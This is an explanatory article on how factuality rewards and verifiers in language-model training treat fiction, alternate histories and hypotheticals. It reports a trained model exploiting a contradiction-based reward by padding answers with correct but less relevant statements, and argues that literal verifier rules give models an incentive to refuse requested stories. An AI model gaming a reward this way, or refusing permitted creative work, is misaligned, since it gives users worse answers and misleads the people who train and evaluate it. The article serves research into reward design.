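Binary RAR's verifier is Qwen3-32B, prompted to act as a professional fact-checker and to accept reasonable inferences, omissions and background information that the search results don't contradict. Tong Chen and colleagues published the full prompt. A response scores 1 even if it contains information absent from the documents, and 0 only if it clearly contradicts them, for example with a wrong date, name, event or outcome. Under these instructions, the lighthouse story should score 1, and the Napoleon text should score 0 because it gives the wrong outcome for the battle and the wrong year for Napoleon's death.

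What counts as clear is a matter of judgment. One worked example in VeriScore's three-label prompt gives the label "contradicted" to the claim that Vikings used their longships to transport livestock. According to the search result printed with it, Vikings carried horses in boats very similar to longships, but with flat flooring. A verifier that follows this standard might find contradictions where a storyteller wouldn't expect any. If a story places Scarrow Haven on the coast of Cornwall, for instance, the verifier could treat a complete list of Cornish ports that omits it as a contradiction.

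An alternate history might also escape the "contradicted" label. VeriScore labels a claim inconclusive instead if one search result contradicts part of it and another supports that same part. Because VeriScore searches for the claim, "Napoleon won the Battle of Waterloo" could bring up somebody else's alternate history. A verifier that treated that text as fact would then label the claim inconclusive, and the claim would pass a contradiction rule. The verifier is prompted to consider whether a source is trustworthy, so this may seldom happen.

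Tong Chen and colleagues tried rewarding the share of claims that evidence didn't contradict. This "conflict-only VeriScore" reduces the noise from bad searches, because irrelevant documents contradict nothing and every response then gets the same reward. However, the model learned to exploit it by producing correct statements that were less relevant to the question, and answer quality declined.

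The Napoleon example suggests why. Every harmless claim lowers the share of claims that are contradicted. Invented details would lower it too, but they are riskier in an answer about a real subject, where a document might contradict them. A story could be padded with either kind of claim. Tong Chen and colleagues trained on factual prompts, though, so the idea that this reward would produce padded stories is conjecture.

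### Whether the verifier knows about the premise

The two rows for the second moon differ only in whether the verifier takes the supposition into account. A verifier that checks one claim at a time usually can't do this. In VeriScore, and the version Tong Chen and colleagues used for training, the verifier receives the claim and the search results but not the user's request. The words "suppose Earth had a second moon" therefore reach the verifier only if the extractor writes them into each claim.

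Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, propose a test for whether a claim has lost context it needed. They write a second version of the claim with as much context as possible, search for evidence on each version separately, and compare the verdicts. In their example, John Smith expresses support for government regulation during a podcast about electric vehicles. If the extractor shortens this to "John Smith supports government regulations", a checker may find that he opposes regulation of AI or healthcare and call the claim false.

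The claim "Earth's second moon circles it in about ten days" would fail this test because it conflicts with any page that says Earth has one moon. The same claim with "if Earth had a second moon" in front of it does not. The shortened claim also breaks another of their requirements, that a claim must be true whenever the source text is true, since the conditional can be true even if Earth has only one moon. By this standard, the error is in the extraction, not in the answer.

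A claim that keeps the "if" can still fail under the support rule. It passes only if the search finds a page about the same hypothetical or the verifier works out the orbit itself. Song and colleagues found that claims were often judged unsupported when checking them required reasoning beyond what was in the snippets.

Alternate histories are harder to protect from being marked false because they use the plain past tense. "Napoleon won the Battle of Waterloo" is an accurate extract from such a story, and adding the surrounding sentences may not change its meaning, since they describe the same imaginary world. Often only the user's request shows that the text is fiction, so the verifier must be given that request and designed to take it into account.

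Binary RAR's verifier is given the user's request, placed between the search results and the response. But its instructions don't mention fiction, hypotheticals or role-play, and they describe anything that contradicts "the world knowledge shown in the search results" as an error. Tong Chen and colleagues say that the verifier looks for contradictions in the context of the user's request, which could leave room for a requested story. But under their formal definition, the verifier looks for contradictions between the documents and the request and response taken together, so a false premise in the request could count against the model.

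The Napoleon text fails under a literal reading of the instructions, even though the user asked for it. Qwen3-32B might classify the text as a story and pass it anyway. The published results don't show whether it would, because they measure hallucination on biographies, descriptions of real entities and short factual questions.

The literal reading also gives a model an incentive to refuse. A response that declines to write the alternate history and explains that Napoleon lost would score 1. Tong Chen and colleagues sampled eight responses to each prompt. If one refused and the other seven wrote the story, the GRPO formula would give the refusal an advantage of 2.65 and each story an advantage of −0.38. A later section covers whether trained models refuse such requests.

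### Characters who share a name with somebody real

The lighthouse story passed the contradiction rule partly because the imagined search found no real Wilmot Dace. Writers often give their characters more common names. If the keeper were called Robert Stevenson, a search would find the Scottish engineer of that name, who was born in Glasgow and built the Bell Rock lighthouse. Evidence about the engineer would make "Robert Stevenson was born in Scarrow Haven" fail both rules and "Robert Stevenson worked on a lighthouse" pass both, although both sentences are about the keeper.

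Such mix-ups also occur in ordinary fact-checking. Song and colleagues asked three annotators about the claim that Jessica Barboza was born in São Paulo. Wikipedia has a Jessica Barboza born in Maracaibo, Venezuela, but another search result showed someone of the same name from São Paulo, and the annotators did not agree at all. On another claim, that Luis Guillermo Rivera has written literary criticism, one annotator accepted a search result about a different writer, Guillermo Sucre.

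Metropolitansky and Larson describe a case where a verifier could reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. The claim "Miller has been described as an architect" comes from a sentence about Stephen Miller as the architect of President Trump's immigration policies. The verifier might find a John Miller who designs buildings and count that as support. Any match for an invented character is likewise to the wrong person, because the character doesn't exist.

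Claims about established characters can pass because encyclopedias describe those characters. *FACTSCORE* checks only whether the source supports a claim, and Wikipedia supports the claim that Sherlock Holmes lived at 221B Baker Street. A new Holmes story would earn credit for each familiar detail it repeats, but its new events would fail for lack of evidence, as they do for Dace. A story in which Holmes retires to Cornwall could fail under both rules, because he retires to Sussex in Conan Doyle's stories. The verifier would be treating the original stories as a factual record, and a support rule would reward imitating them over inventing new events.

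### VeriScore's results on stories

These are the verdicts a verifier gives when it follows its rule, but actual verifiers make mistakes. Song and colleagues compared four language models with human annotators on the 320 claims. The models' F1 scores for identifying unsupported claims ranged from 0.64 to 0.76, where 1 is perfect.

Some verifier errors might favor fiction. Min and colleagues found that a Llama-based verifier accepted the unsupported claim that Samuel Oboh is Nigerian, even when it could read retrieved passages. They attribute this to an association between the name and the nationality, and note that a Wikipedia passage calls him a Canadian architect. When they used ChatGPT as the verifier, it also erred mostly by accepting unsupported claims. If verifiers accept claims because they sound plausible, an ordinary detail about an invented person could pass the support rule.

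Song and colleagues ran VeriScore on stories that 16 models wrote from 50 prompts each. The prompts came from WritingPrompts, a collection of story premises from Reddit. The average F1@K ranged from 1.9 out of 100 for Claude 3 Opus to 13.3 for DBRX. On biographies, Claude 3 Opus scored 52.7 and DBRX scored 46.5.

The stories yielded so few claims that Song and colleagues set K to 1. With K at 1, a story's recall is 1 if it has at least one supported claim and 0 otherwise, so a model's average recall is the share of its stories with at least one supported claim. That share ranged from 2% to 18% across models. GPT-4o's share was 8%, or four of 50 stories, although its stories averaged almost 49 sentences.

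These scores are as low as expected from the support rule, but they don't show how often the verifier rejected invented sentences. VeriScore's extractor is supposed to skip fiction, and the formula gives 0 both to a story with no extracted claims and to one whose claims all fail. The published averages don't separate these cases. Song and colleagues read the claims extracted from two models' stories and judged that 71% of GPT-4o's and 83% of Gemma's could be verified, so much of what reached the verifier may have been about the real world.

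They conclude that VeriScore works well on fictional text, and they consider the share of factual content less of a concern in creative writing than in answers to factual questions. That is reasonable for an evaluation, where a researcher can set the story scores aside, but a training algorithm uses every score it receives. If developers used this F1@1 score as a reward for stories, a story with no checkable claims would get 0, while one whose only extracted claim was that Paris is in France would get 1.

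## What happens when the verifier is the model's own confidence?

A verifier can judge a claim without search results by checking how consistently a language model answers a question about it. This works on factual text because models tend to be right more often when their answers agree. Agreement is a weaker sign of correctness in fiction, because writers choose details that nobody could guess or that deliberately contradict what everybody knows.

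### Scoring a claim by agreement among answers

Tian and colleagues, who trained models on Wikipedia-based verdicts, also built a scorer that needs no reference text:

1. GPT-3.5 extracts the atomic claims from a response.
2. GPT-3.5 rewrites each claim as a question. "Yo-Yo Ma plays the cello" becomes "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?" The shorter "What does Yo-Yo Ma play?" would be a poor choice, because a model might answer "basketball".
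3. A language model answers the question 20 times, with some randomness in the sampling.
4. A program groups answers that contain the same words, ignoring common ones such as "the". The claim's score is the share of answers in the largest group.

If 14 of the 20 answers are "cello", the claim scores 0.7. A response's score is the average of its claims' scores, and DPO then trains on pairs of responses as it does with the Wikipedia scorer. The table gives the percentage of correct claims before and after each kind of training.

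| Model and task | Before | Wikipedia scorer | Confidence scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1, biographies | 56.8 | 81.2 | 78.3 |
| Llama-1, medical questions | 63.0 | 70.7 | 64.2 |
| Llama-2, biographies | 70.1 | 89.5 | 84.6 |
| Llama-2, medical questions | 63.5 | 78.3 | 70.4 |

Training on confidence helped in all four cases, but less than training on Wikipedia verdicts. In Llama-1's biographies, it left slightly fewer wrong claims per response than the Wikipedia version did (2.9 against 3.8), but it also cut correct claims from 13.8 to 10.6, while the Wikipedia version added some. On medical questions, Llama-1's wrong claims rose from 6.3 to 6.9 per answer after confidence training. The comparison somewhat favors the Wikipedia version, because *FACTSCORE* was used both to train it and to score the results. Human raters checked only the Wikipedia version.

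"The model's own confidence" is a loose description of this scorer, because Llama-1 generated all the sampled answers, even when Llama-2 was the model being trained.

### KLCF: a checklist and a learned judge

A more recent method does all its searching before training. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward called KLCF, which is meant to make a model state more of the knowledge it already has and make fewer claims that go beyond it.

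For each training question, the method samples eight responses from the base model, which has been trained only to predict text. It extracts the claims, checks them against a copy of Wikipedia and labels each one supported, refuted or not enough information. The supported claims, minus duplicates and unimportant ones, form a factual checklist for that question. The supported and refuted claims are used to train a truthfulness reward model, a small model that scores a claim from 0 to 1 without looking anything up.

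During reinforcement learning, a program compares each new response with the checklist. If the response agrees with a items, contradicts b and leaves out m, then

recall = a/(a + b + m), precision = a/(a + b),

and truth is the reward model's average score over all the claims in the response. The factual part of the reward is a weighted sum of the three. In the best version, recall and precision each had a weight of 1/4 and truth had 1/2. A response that agrees with six of ten items, contradicts one, omits three and has an average truth score of 0.8 gets 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.86 + 0.5 × 0.8, or about 0.76. Smaller terms for general quality, length and format complete the reward.

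This training raised the base Qwen2.5-14B model's *FACTSCORE* result from 46.8% to 61.2%, while online training with *FACTSCORE* as the reward raised it to 54.8%. On LongFact, KLCF raised recall with a target of 64 claims from 0.61 to 0.78 and precision from 0.69 to 0.70. The advantage over *FACTSCORE* training was less clear when Li and colleagues started from a model already trained to reason. *FACTSCORE* training then scored higher on its own metric, 57.6% against 55.7%, but KLCF kept far more detail.

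The truthfulness model has to be used with the checklist, because training on it alone leads a model to avoid errors by leaving things out, much as search-based precision does. When it was the only factual reward, the *FACTSCORE* result rose to 69.6%, but recall on one set of Wikipedia-based questions fell from 0.66 to 0.37. The win rate on LongFact, as scored by a judge, was 36.8%, compared with 94.6% for the combined reward.

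KLCF's main practical advantage is speed. After a one-time preparation of 20 hours, it scored a response in 2.0 seconds, compared with 10.6 for FACTSCORE and 10.9 for VeriScore. But its truthfulness model was trained on verdicts based on Wikipedia, so KLCF depends on an outside source even though it runs no searches during training.

### The lighthouse keeper and Waterloo again

In the first story from the previous section, the invented keeper, Wilmot Dace, was born in the invented port of Scarrow Haven. These scorers would turn that claim into the question "Where was Wilmot Dace born?" and put it to a model that hasn't seen the story. If three of ten sampled answers are "London" and the other seven each name a different town, the largest group holds three answers, so the claim scores 0.3.

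The counterfactual claim "Napoleon won the Battle of Waterloo" becomes the question "Who won the Battle of Waterloo?" If nine answers are "Wellington" and one is "Napoleon", the published scorer gives the claim 0.9. This is the share of answers in the largest group, and the scorer never checks whether those answers match the claim.

| Claim | Share of answers in the largest group (published rule) | Share of answers that match the claim |
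|---|---|---|
| Dace was born in Scarrow Haven | 0.3 | 0 |
| Napoleon won at Waterloo | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Wellington won at Waterloo | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The shortcut does little harm in a biography. If the model has one dominant answer to a question, it has usually put that answer in the biography too, so strong agreement is a fair sign that the claim is right. In an alternate history, the writer departs from the dominant answer on purpose, so agreement is no longer a sign that the claim matches it. The Napoleon text could therefore score much higher than the lighthouse story under the published rule. A scorer that matched answers to claims would give both a low score.

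The wording of the question also affects the score. GPT-3.5 has to make each question unambiguous, and it might write "Where was Wilmot Dace, the lighthouse keeper of Scarrow Haven, born?" Many of the answers would then probably be "Scarrow Haven", and the same invented detail would score well. Tian and colleagues also tested a variant that needs less compute, which resamples the names in the response instead of asking questions. If the model sees the preceding text while resampling, it should easily reproduce a name that has already appeared in the story, so repetition would count as confidence.

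Under a support rule, stories about invented people tie at 0 and give no training signal. Agreement scores vary from claim to claim, so the averages for such stories would nearly always differ, and DPO could train on almost every pair. It would favor the story whose details are easier to guess, so a story in which the keeper's dog is called Max would probably beat one in which it is called Ozymandias. This follows from the scoring rule, but nobody appears to have trained a model on stories this way.

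KLCF handles the two texts differently. Its published training prompts all ask for information, so the effects described here are inferred for a developer who added requests for stories. Wikipedia has nothing on Dace, so claims about him would be labeled "not enough information" and left out of both the checklist and the truthfulness model's training set. If that left the checklist empty, the recall formula would divide by zero. The truthfulness model would still score every claim about Dace, although it was trained only on claims that Wikipedia supports or contradicts. It would take an experiment to find out whether it would treat an invented birthplace as true, false or something in between.

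For the alternate history, the claim "Napoleon won the Battle of Waterloo" would contradict Wikipedia, and the truthfulness model would learn to score such claims as false. The checklist would come from responses that are also alternate histories, so its supported items would mostly be background facts, such as Waterloo being south of Brussels. The reward would then favor a story that included these facts and changed as little as possible.

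### Models can agree about things that don't exist

The example assumed that answers about Dace would scatter. *Shared Imagination* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) gives reasons to doubt this. It tested 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Meta. One model made up a concept in a subject such as physics or law, wrote a multiple-choice question about it and marked one of the four options as correct. A second model then answered the question with no other information.

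The models correctly answered 54% of the questions they did not refuse, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. When the first model wrote a paragraph about its concept before writing the question, the figure rose to 86%, even though the second model never saw the paragraph. Three of the researchers tried 340 of the questions themselves and did much worse. The right option was often the longest, but always choosing the longest would not have matched the models' results.

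The effect also appeared in questions about imagined stories. One question was about the message hidden in an antique locket that Sarah found in the basement, and the answer marked correct was a secret code. Models got 54% of such questions right, or 58% when the question writer had first written a short story. They attempted to answer about 84% of them.

Multiple choice is much easier than the task in a confidence scorer, which offers no options. Zhou and colleagues came closest to testing the harder task by showing four open models only the question and measuring how probable each option was as a free-text answer. The most probable option was right about a third of the time on questions written without a paragraph, so most of the agreement was gone, and around half the time on questions based on a paragraph. Open-ended answers about an invented person should therefore vary more than the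 headline figures suggest, but probably not at random.

This matters for a reward because agreement between models would then reflect shared habits of invention. A story with secret codes in antique lockets could look confident, and a reward for confidence would push a model to write more such details. The experiment involved no training, so this is conjecture. It is also uncertain how far the result applies to current models. Models released before ChatGPT did little better than chance, while the base versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B did about as well as their instruction-tuned versions. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the shared habits come from the pretraining text, which has changed since 2024.

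In the same experiments, models were better at detecting an invented concept when asked directly whether it was real than when a multiple-choice question offered "the concept does not exist" as a fifth option. A scorer that only prompts for an answer may therefore get a confident one about something the model would classify as fictional if asked directly.

### Familiar fiction and newly invented names

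Confidence depends partly on whether a fiction is already well known. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) tested 21 open models on statements about cities, medical treatments and word definitions. They compared statements from established fiction, such as one placing SpongeBob SquarePants's home, Bikini Bottom, in the Pacific Ocean, with statements about made-up names, such as one placing the city of Norminsk in the country of Jamoates.

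One of their checks is close to a confidence score. They measured the probability each model gave to the final part of a statement, such as the country in which a city lies. On average, true statements got the highest probabilities, followed by false statements about real things, statements from established fiction, and statements with made-up names. A confidence scorer that used these probabilities would rate a plausible falsehood about a real city above a correct statement about Bikini Bottom, and would rate a writer's own inventions lowest.

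Their main experiment instead tested whether exposure to fictional statements changes what a model accepts about the real world. They put 100 fictional or made-up statements before a true statement and asked the model whether the true one was true, false or neither. The retraction rate is the share of true statements that the model accepted without this context but not with it. For cities, the median rate across models was 0.27 after established fiction and 0.51 to 0.53 after made-up names. For word definitions, it was 0.34 after established fiction and 0.49 or 0.67 after made-up words, depending on how the words were constructed.

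Classifications based on the models' internal activations were much more stable. Dies and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to separate true statements from the rest. They then retrained the probes with the fictional or made-up statements counted as true. In every condition, fewer than 8% of the true statements stopped being classified as true. This test also differs from the earlier one in what it changes, since it alters only the labels the probe learns from, not the prompt.

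The prompt result matters for any confidence scorer that shows the verifier the whole story for context, because the made-up names could lower the verifier's confidence in the story's real facts. However, a list of 100 disconnected statements is very different from a story, and Dies and colleagues did not measure a model's confidence in a fictional statement after it had read the fiction the statement comes from.

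### Playing a character without adopting the character's beliefs

Role-play is a clearer test of whether a model separates what it states from what it represents as true. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models speak as 15 historical characters, such as Darwin in 1882. They wrote false statements that each character would have believed, such as that a luminiferous ether carries light waves. A probe scored these statements on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones.

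After fine-tuning on 300 in-character answers per character, Llama 3.3 70B identified itself as the character 98% of the time, but the probe score of the character's false beliefs rose by only 0.05. The researchers had the model assert one of these beliefs and then challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." It stood by the belief 14% of the time, compared with 65% for true statements that the character would also have accepted.

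A more intensive method, Open Character Training, first trains the model to follow a written description of the character's outlook, then trains it on the character's reflections about itself. This raised the probe score by 0.12, and the model defended its character's false beliefs 62% of the time. More intensive training can therefore weaken the separation between role and belief. "Belief" here refers to probe scores and behavior under challenge, and Sturgeon and colleagues caution that a probe may detect how plausible or coherent a statement is rather than whether the model treats it as true.

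If a model plays Darwin after light training and still represents the ether as false, a confidence reward that compares claims with what the model represents as true will reliably penalize the performance. An accidental error can be harder to catch, because the model's confidence in the right answer may be low. The model might contain the information needed to tell deliberate fiction from a mistake, but a single truth score doesn't use it. If the verifier answered its questions while playing Darwin, its answers might agree with the character, and the ether claim could pass.

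The study used no factuality reward, so it doesn't directly test either case. Its main results also concern historical people, and even an error about a historical person is a claim about the real world, unlike a statement about Gandalf's staff. Gandalf and other invented characters appear among the study's additional controls.

### Whether training can blur the line

A confidence scorer also depends on the verifier still being able to tell real things from fictional ones. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, measured this ability after training that deliberately taught models falsehoods. They asked models to complete "Is e real or fictional? It is", with a name in place of e, and recorded the probability of "real". Their measure is the average probability for 24 real entities minus the average for 24 fictional ones, so 1 means perfect separation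 and 0 means none. They ran the test once with famous fiction such as Hogwarts and once with new inventions such as the Ondari River.

One experiment compared two ways of teaching falsehoods to Qwen3-8B. In the first, a model was trained on about 10,000 documents that all treated one false fact as true. In the second, a model was trained on documents about many different facts, each preceded by a label in the prompt stating the fact that the document assumed. The second model kept most of the original model's separation between real and fictional entities, whether the fictional ones were famous or newly invented, while the first model lost it. Scores on three general capability tests hardly changed under either method, so those tests would not have revealed the damage.

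The labeled training also included true facts and ordinary instructions, which could account for some of the difference, so the label itself may protect a model's grasp of reality less than the result suggests. The result also may not apply to training on explicitly requested stories, because the label presented the falsehoods as facts, whereas a request for a story presents them as fiction.

Factuality training pushes in the opposite direction, toward true statements, and Sutradhar and Roger did not test how it affects this separation. Their result is still relevant to choosing which copy of a model should act as the verifier. Tian and colleagues collected their confidence scores before training, and KLCF prepares its truthfulness model in advance, so later changes in the model being trained can't alter the verdicts. A developer who let the model score itself throughout training would need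 to check separately that it could still tell an invented river from a real one.

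## Does exempting fiction from checking solve the problem?

If a checker can't reliably tell an invented detail from a mistake, the simplest remedy is to exempt fiction from checking. Developers do this with a gate, a rule that decides whether a reward applies to a given prompt, sentence or response. The published gates probably catch most plain requests for a story, but they are weaker on texts that mix fact with invention. A story that the gate misses can also affect training, even if the checker finds no claims in it.

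### Sorting the prompts

*FLAME*, by Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), is a training method that treats requests differently depending on whether they demand a factual response. Lin and colleagues contrast a request for a brief history of coffee, which needs accuracy, with a request for a story about a pig who goes to the moon, which needs imagination. To classify each instruction, they prompt a Llama-2 model with 70 billion parameters, already fine-tuned to follow instructions. It classified 241 of the roughly 800 instructions in Alpaca Eval, a general test of instruction following, as fact-based.

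The gate first matters in supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate example responses. The examples for fact-based instructions come from the pretrained model itself, and the rest come from people. Lin and colleagues chose this split because of a pilot experiment on biographies. When they ran DPO with biographies written from retrieved documents as the preferred responses, factual precision fell from 35.7% to 23.5%, even though those biographies were more accurate than the model's own. They suspect that such examples teach a model to state things it doesn't know.

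In the DPO stage, every instruction has preference pairs chosen for how well the responses follow it. Fact-based instructions also have pairs chosen for accuracy. The model writes four responses, a retrieval-based checker computes the share of correct claims in each, and the highest and lowest scorers form a pair. With both stages gated, biography precision was 47.9%, compared with 42.3% after ordinary training, and a GPT-4 judge preferred the gated model's answers on Alpaca Eval 51.2% of the time.

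Lin and colleagues also drop an accuracy pair if the two responses' instruction-following scores differ by more than 0.5 on a five-point scale. This could protect some stories that the classifier mislabels. If it labels a request for a Napoleonic alternate history as fact-based, the response rated most accurate might be one that declines to write the story and explains who won at Waterloo. That response should score so low on instruction-following that the pair is dropped. A dull story with fewer inventions could still beat a lively one, because their instruction-following scores may be close.

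The ablation shows what the gate contributes. Each win rate compares a model with one that had the same kind of training but no factuality data, so 50 means a tie.

| Training stage | Gate | Win rate on Alpaca Eval | Biography precision | Correct / wrong claims per biography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | None | 47.6 | 48.4 | 20.5 / 21.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Instructions | 51.2 | 49.5 | 19.9 / 19.5 |
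| DPO | None | 46.8 | 46.8 | 21.7 / 25.3 |
| DPO | Instructions | 51.7 | 45.0 | 23.7 / 30.3 |
| DPO | Instructions and sentences | 51.3 | 42.9 | 25.5 / 36.8 |

In the DPO stage, the gate raised the Alpaca Eval win rate by almost five points and lowered biography precision by almost two. So applying accuracy pairs to every instruction makes the model somewhat less helpful in general, and the gate prevents this. It is unclear how much of the harm fell on stories, because the published win rates are averages over many kinds of request.

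Lin and colleagues also measured response lengths, which hint at whether the accuracy training affected responses to instructions that weren't fact-based. Adding the gated accuracy pairs to DPO shortened responses to the fact-based Alpaca Eval instructions by about 4%, while the average length over all the instructions hardly changed. Responses to the other instructions must therefore have become roughly 2% longer, so the shortening seems to have been limited to factual answers. But length is a crude measure, because a story can lose its invented details without getting shorter.

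Binary RAR's filter applies earlier, when the developers choose the training data. Tong Chen and colleagues started with WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and a chatbot, and had GPT-4.1 select examples with verifiable factual content.

Their other condition, that a training prompt have at least three saved web pages, does little to exclude alternate histories. A request to imagine Napoleon's victory at Waterloo passes easily because there are thousands of good pages about Waterloo, and those pages contain the evidence that will contradict the story. The condition is more likely to remove a story about an unknown lighthouse keeper, which a contradiction rule would not have penalized. Keeping alternate histories out therefore depends almost entirely on the GPT-4.1 filter.

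### Sorting the sentences

VeriScore puts its exemption inside the claim extractor. Song and colleagues instruct the extractor to look for claims about a single event or state involving things in the real world, and to pass over advice, subjective opinions and fictional stories. They tested this on GPT-4's responses to 200 prompts from each of several sources and computed the average number of verifiable claims per sentence:

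- creative stories from WritingPrompts: 0.03
- general chatbot requests from ShareGPT: 0.92
- explanations for laypeople: 1.71
- answers to history questions: 1.90
- biographies: 2.08
- continuations of passages from recent nonfiction books: 2.31

The stories averaged 34 sentences, and the extractor found about one claim per story. It would have found about 70 in a biography of that length.

Song and colleagues conclude that the extractor separates verifiable from unverifiable content. The numbers support this for ordinary stories, but they don't show whether the extractor keeps the right sentences. One wrongly extracted sentence would have little effect on the score of a biography with 70 claims, but it would determine the score of a story with only one.

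The extractor also has to recognize fiction from very little text, because it is given only a few sentences around the one it is working on. For question answering, Song and colleagues include the user's question as well. For other tasks they leave out the request, but they add the opening sentence of a long paragraph. Without a request such as "write a story in which Napoleon wins", the extractor has to infer the fiction from those sentences, which may describe troop movements just as a history book would. The stories in the test came from Reddit premises, and many of them are recognizable as fantasy within a line or two, so an alternate history written like a textbook would be a harder test.

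*VeriFastScore* (2025), a faster metric based on VeriScore, still requires claims to be about real-world entities or events. Its datasets use claims and labels produced by VeriScore, so they may well include VeriScore's mistakes on fiction.

*FLAME* suggests that sorting at this level can increase errors. Lin and colleagues used a second classifier to try to exclude sentences that need no fact-check from the accuracy score, such as the "Of course." that opens a reply about the Commodore 64. Wrong claims per biography rose from 30.3 to 36.8 (last row of the table above). Lin and colleagues think the classifier wasn't accurate enough and added noise to the reward. This happened even with biographies, where deciding which sentences are factual ought to be fairly easy.

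### How an exemption gets lost

Researchers often reuse a metric's name but change its instructions. Tong Chen and colleagues wrote a new extraction prompt to train their VeriScore baseline and also used it for evaluation. The prompt excludes personal opinions, suggestions, advice, instructions, personal experiences, code, mathematical derivations and speculation that no documentation or user discussion reports, but it does not list fiction among its exclusions. The extractor must find as many claims as possible, copy them exactly even when they look false, and include statements about whether entities exist and how they are related. A fictional statement such as "Osgood Pell had a brother" fits that description.

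A capable model might still leave Pell out, because the prompt also requires that a reader could look the claim up in a reliable source. This extractor, unlike the original, also always receives the user's request, which shows that someone asked for a story. But the exemption that Song and colleagues wrote into VeriScore now depends on the model's judgment. This change probably made little difference to the published results, since the training prompts had already been filtered for factual content. A developer who copied the prompt into a pipeline with more varied requests would run a greater risk of having fiction checked as fact.

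The prompt also creates a problem for hypotheticals. When a response hedges with "may be" or "might be", the extractor should pull out the underlying factual association if documents or user reports support it. An essay's remark that a drier Sahara "might" have delayed some migration could therefore reach the verifier as an unhedged statement about the past.

The wording of the data filter matters more, because it determines whether stories enter training. In the October 2025 version of the paper, the figure captioned as the filter's prompt repeats the claim-verification prompt word for word, apparently by mistake, so that version doesn't document how GPT-4.1 was instructed to treat a story, a role-play or a false premise. A filter for verifiable facts could well accept an alternate history, because it is full of real names and dates.

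Other gates never had an exemption to lose. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, combine a reward model trained on human preferences with two optional checks, one for factuality and one for constraints such as length. A language model called the router reads the user's instruction and chooses the checks. With x as the instruction and y as the response, the total is

r(x, y) = λ·r_RM(x, y) + Σ w_i·a_i(x, y),

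where r_RM is the preference score, each a_i is the score from a check that the router selected, and the weights λ and w_i all equal 1. If the router leaves out the factuality check, accuracy affects the total only through the preference score.

The published router prompt requires a factuality check if the response "potentially contains claims about factual information or world knowledge". This condition is very broad, and the prompt has no separate instructions for fiction. A story about a lighthouse keeper might not meet the condition, but a novel set in wartime London would, because it draws on world knowledge throughout.

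The factuality check that follows is poorly suited to fiction. To save on searches, it compares two responses for their most significant contradiction. It then gathers evidence on that point, from a search engine or the checking model's memory, and scores both responses for accuracy. Two factual answers to the same question should agree, so a contradiction means that at least one is wrong. But stories written from the same premise normally contradict each other. The keeper might drown in one story and marry the harbor master's daughter in another. The check would look for evidence on which ending is true, and the model would still have to score both stories.

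Peng and colleagues also compared using the router with selecting the appropriate check by hand, measuring how often the system picked the better of two responses. With GPT-4o mini in every role, hand selection raised accuracy by 2 to 4 percentage points on the three benchmarks. With Llama 3 8B as the router and factuality checker, it raised accuracy from 52.9% to 73.1% on JudgeBench, a benchmark of hard knowledge questions, and from 66.4% to 79.5% on RM-Bench. A small model may therefore be poor at choosing which check to run. The benchmarks tested factual correctness and instruction following, so they don't show how often either router would send a story to the fact-checker.

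They then trained a model with DPO on pairs chosen by the Llama version. Its accuracy on TriviaQA, a trivia benchmark, was 55.3%, compared with 51.6% for a model trained on pairs chosen by the preference model alone. Its score on MT-Bench, a general conversation test, was 6.1, compared with 6.0. None of the seven reported benchmarks specifically tests fiction.

All of these gates come from research papers, which are an uncertain guide to commercial training. Lin and colleagues leave open whether their gains in both accuracy and helpfulness would hold in large-scale alignment. The published Anthropic and OpenAI norms described earlier distinguish fiction from sincere claims, but they govern a model's behavior and don't determine which prompts a grader scores during training. To show how that filtering works, a developer would have to disclose the filter's wording and its error rate on creative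 requests.

### A story without claims still gets a score

If some story prompts get into training, the reward can still affect the stories even if the extractor works perfectly and skips every invented sentence. The following calculations show why. They are derived from the published formulas, not from any training run.

F1@K gives a score of 0 to any response without a supported claim, and Luo and colleagues still apply this rule in their 2026 evaluation. If a GRPO group contains four stories, K is 20, and three of the stories are pure invention, those three score 0. The fourth mentions that Paris lies on the Seine and that the Eiffel Tower opened in 1889. Its precision is 1 and its recall is 2/20, so it scores 0.18. The advantages are about −0.58 for each of the first three stories and +1.73 for the fourth.

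A group with scores of 1, 0, 0 and 0 gets the same advantages, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. With K at 2,000, the fourth story would score only 0.002, but its advantage would still be +1.73. An occasional stray fact is therefore enough to give one story by far the highest advantage in its group, however good the others are.

Leaving out the division helps, but the reward can still favor a story that contains facts over one that doesn't. Xilun Chen and colleagues leave it out, but the precision term in their main reward would give 0 to a pure story and 2/3 to the story with two facts. The judge's preference for a better story adds only 0.1, less than a sixth of what the two facts add.

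Changing the default score doesn't fix this. If a developer gave every response without claims a score of 1 because it contains no errors, the model would learn to leave real-world claims out of its stories. For example, if three stories with no real-world claims scored 1 and a fourth scored 0.9 because nine of its ten real-world claims passed, the fourth would get an advantage of −1.73. A neutral exemption has to skip the whole group, so that none of the four stories produces a factuality update.

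The zero also discourages a model from avoiding errors on a hard factual question by writing something with no checkable claims, such as vague advice or an imaginary example. A gate that looks only at the response can't distinguish this evasion from a story the user wanted. The model being trained controls the response but not the user's request, which is a strong reason to decide whether the exemption applies based on the request, before the model has written anything.

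Binary RAR avoids the zero, because a pure invention contradicts nothing and scores 1. In the version of the paper for the 2026 ICML conference, Chen and colleagues show theoretically that their method lowers the probability of responses with errors while preserving the distribution of those without. The standard solution for a reward with a KL penalty explains why. The best possible model gives each response the probability

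π*(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β)/Z,

where π_ref is the original model's probability and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. All error-free responses have r = 1, so they are all multiplied by the same number, and their relative frequencies stay the same. If every story about Pell passes, nothing changes at all.

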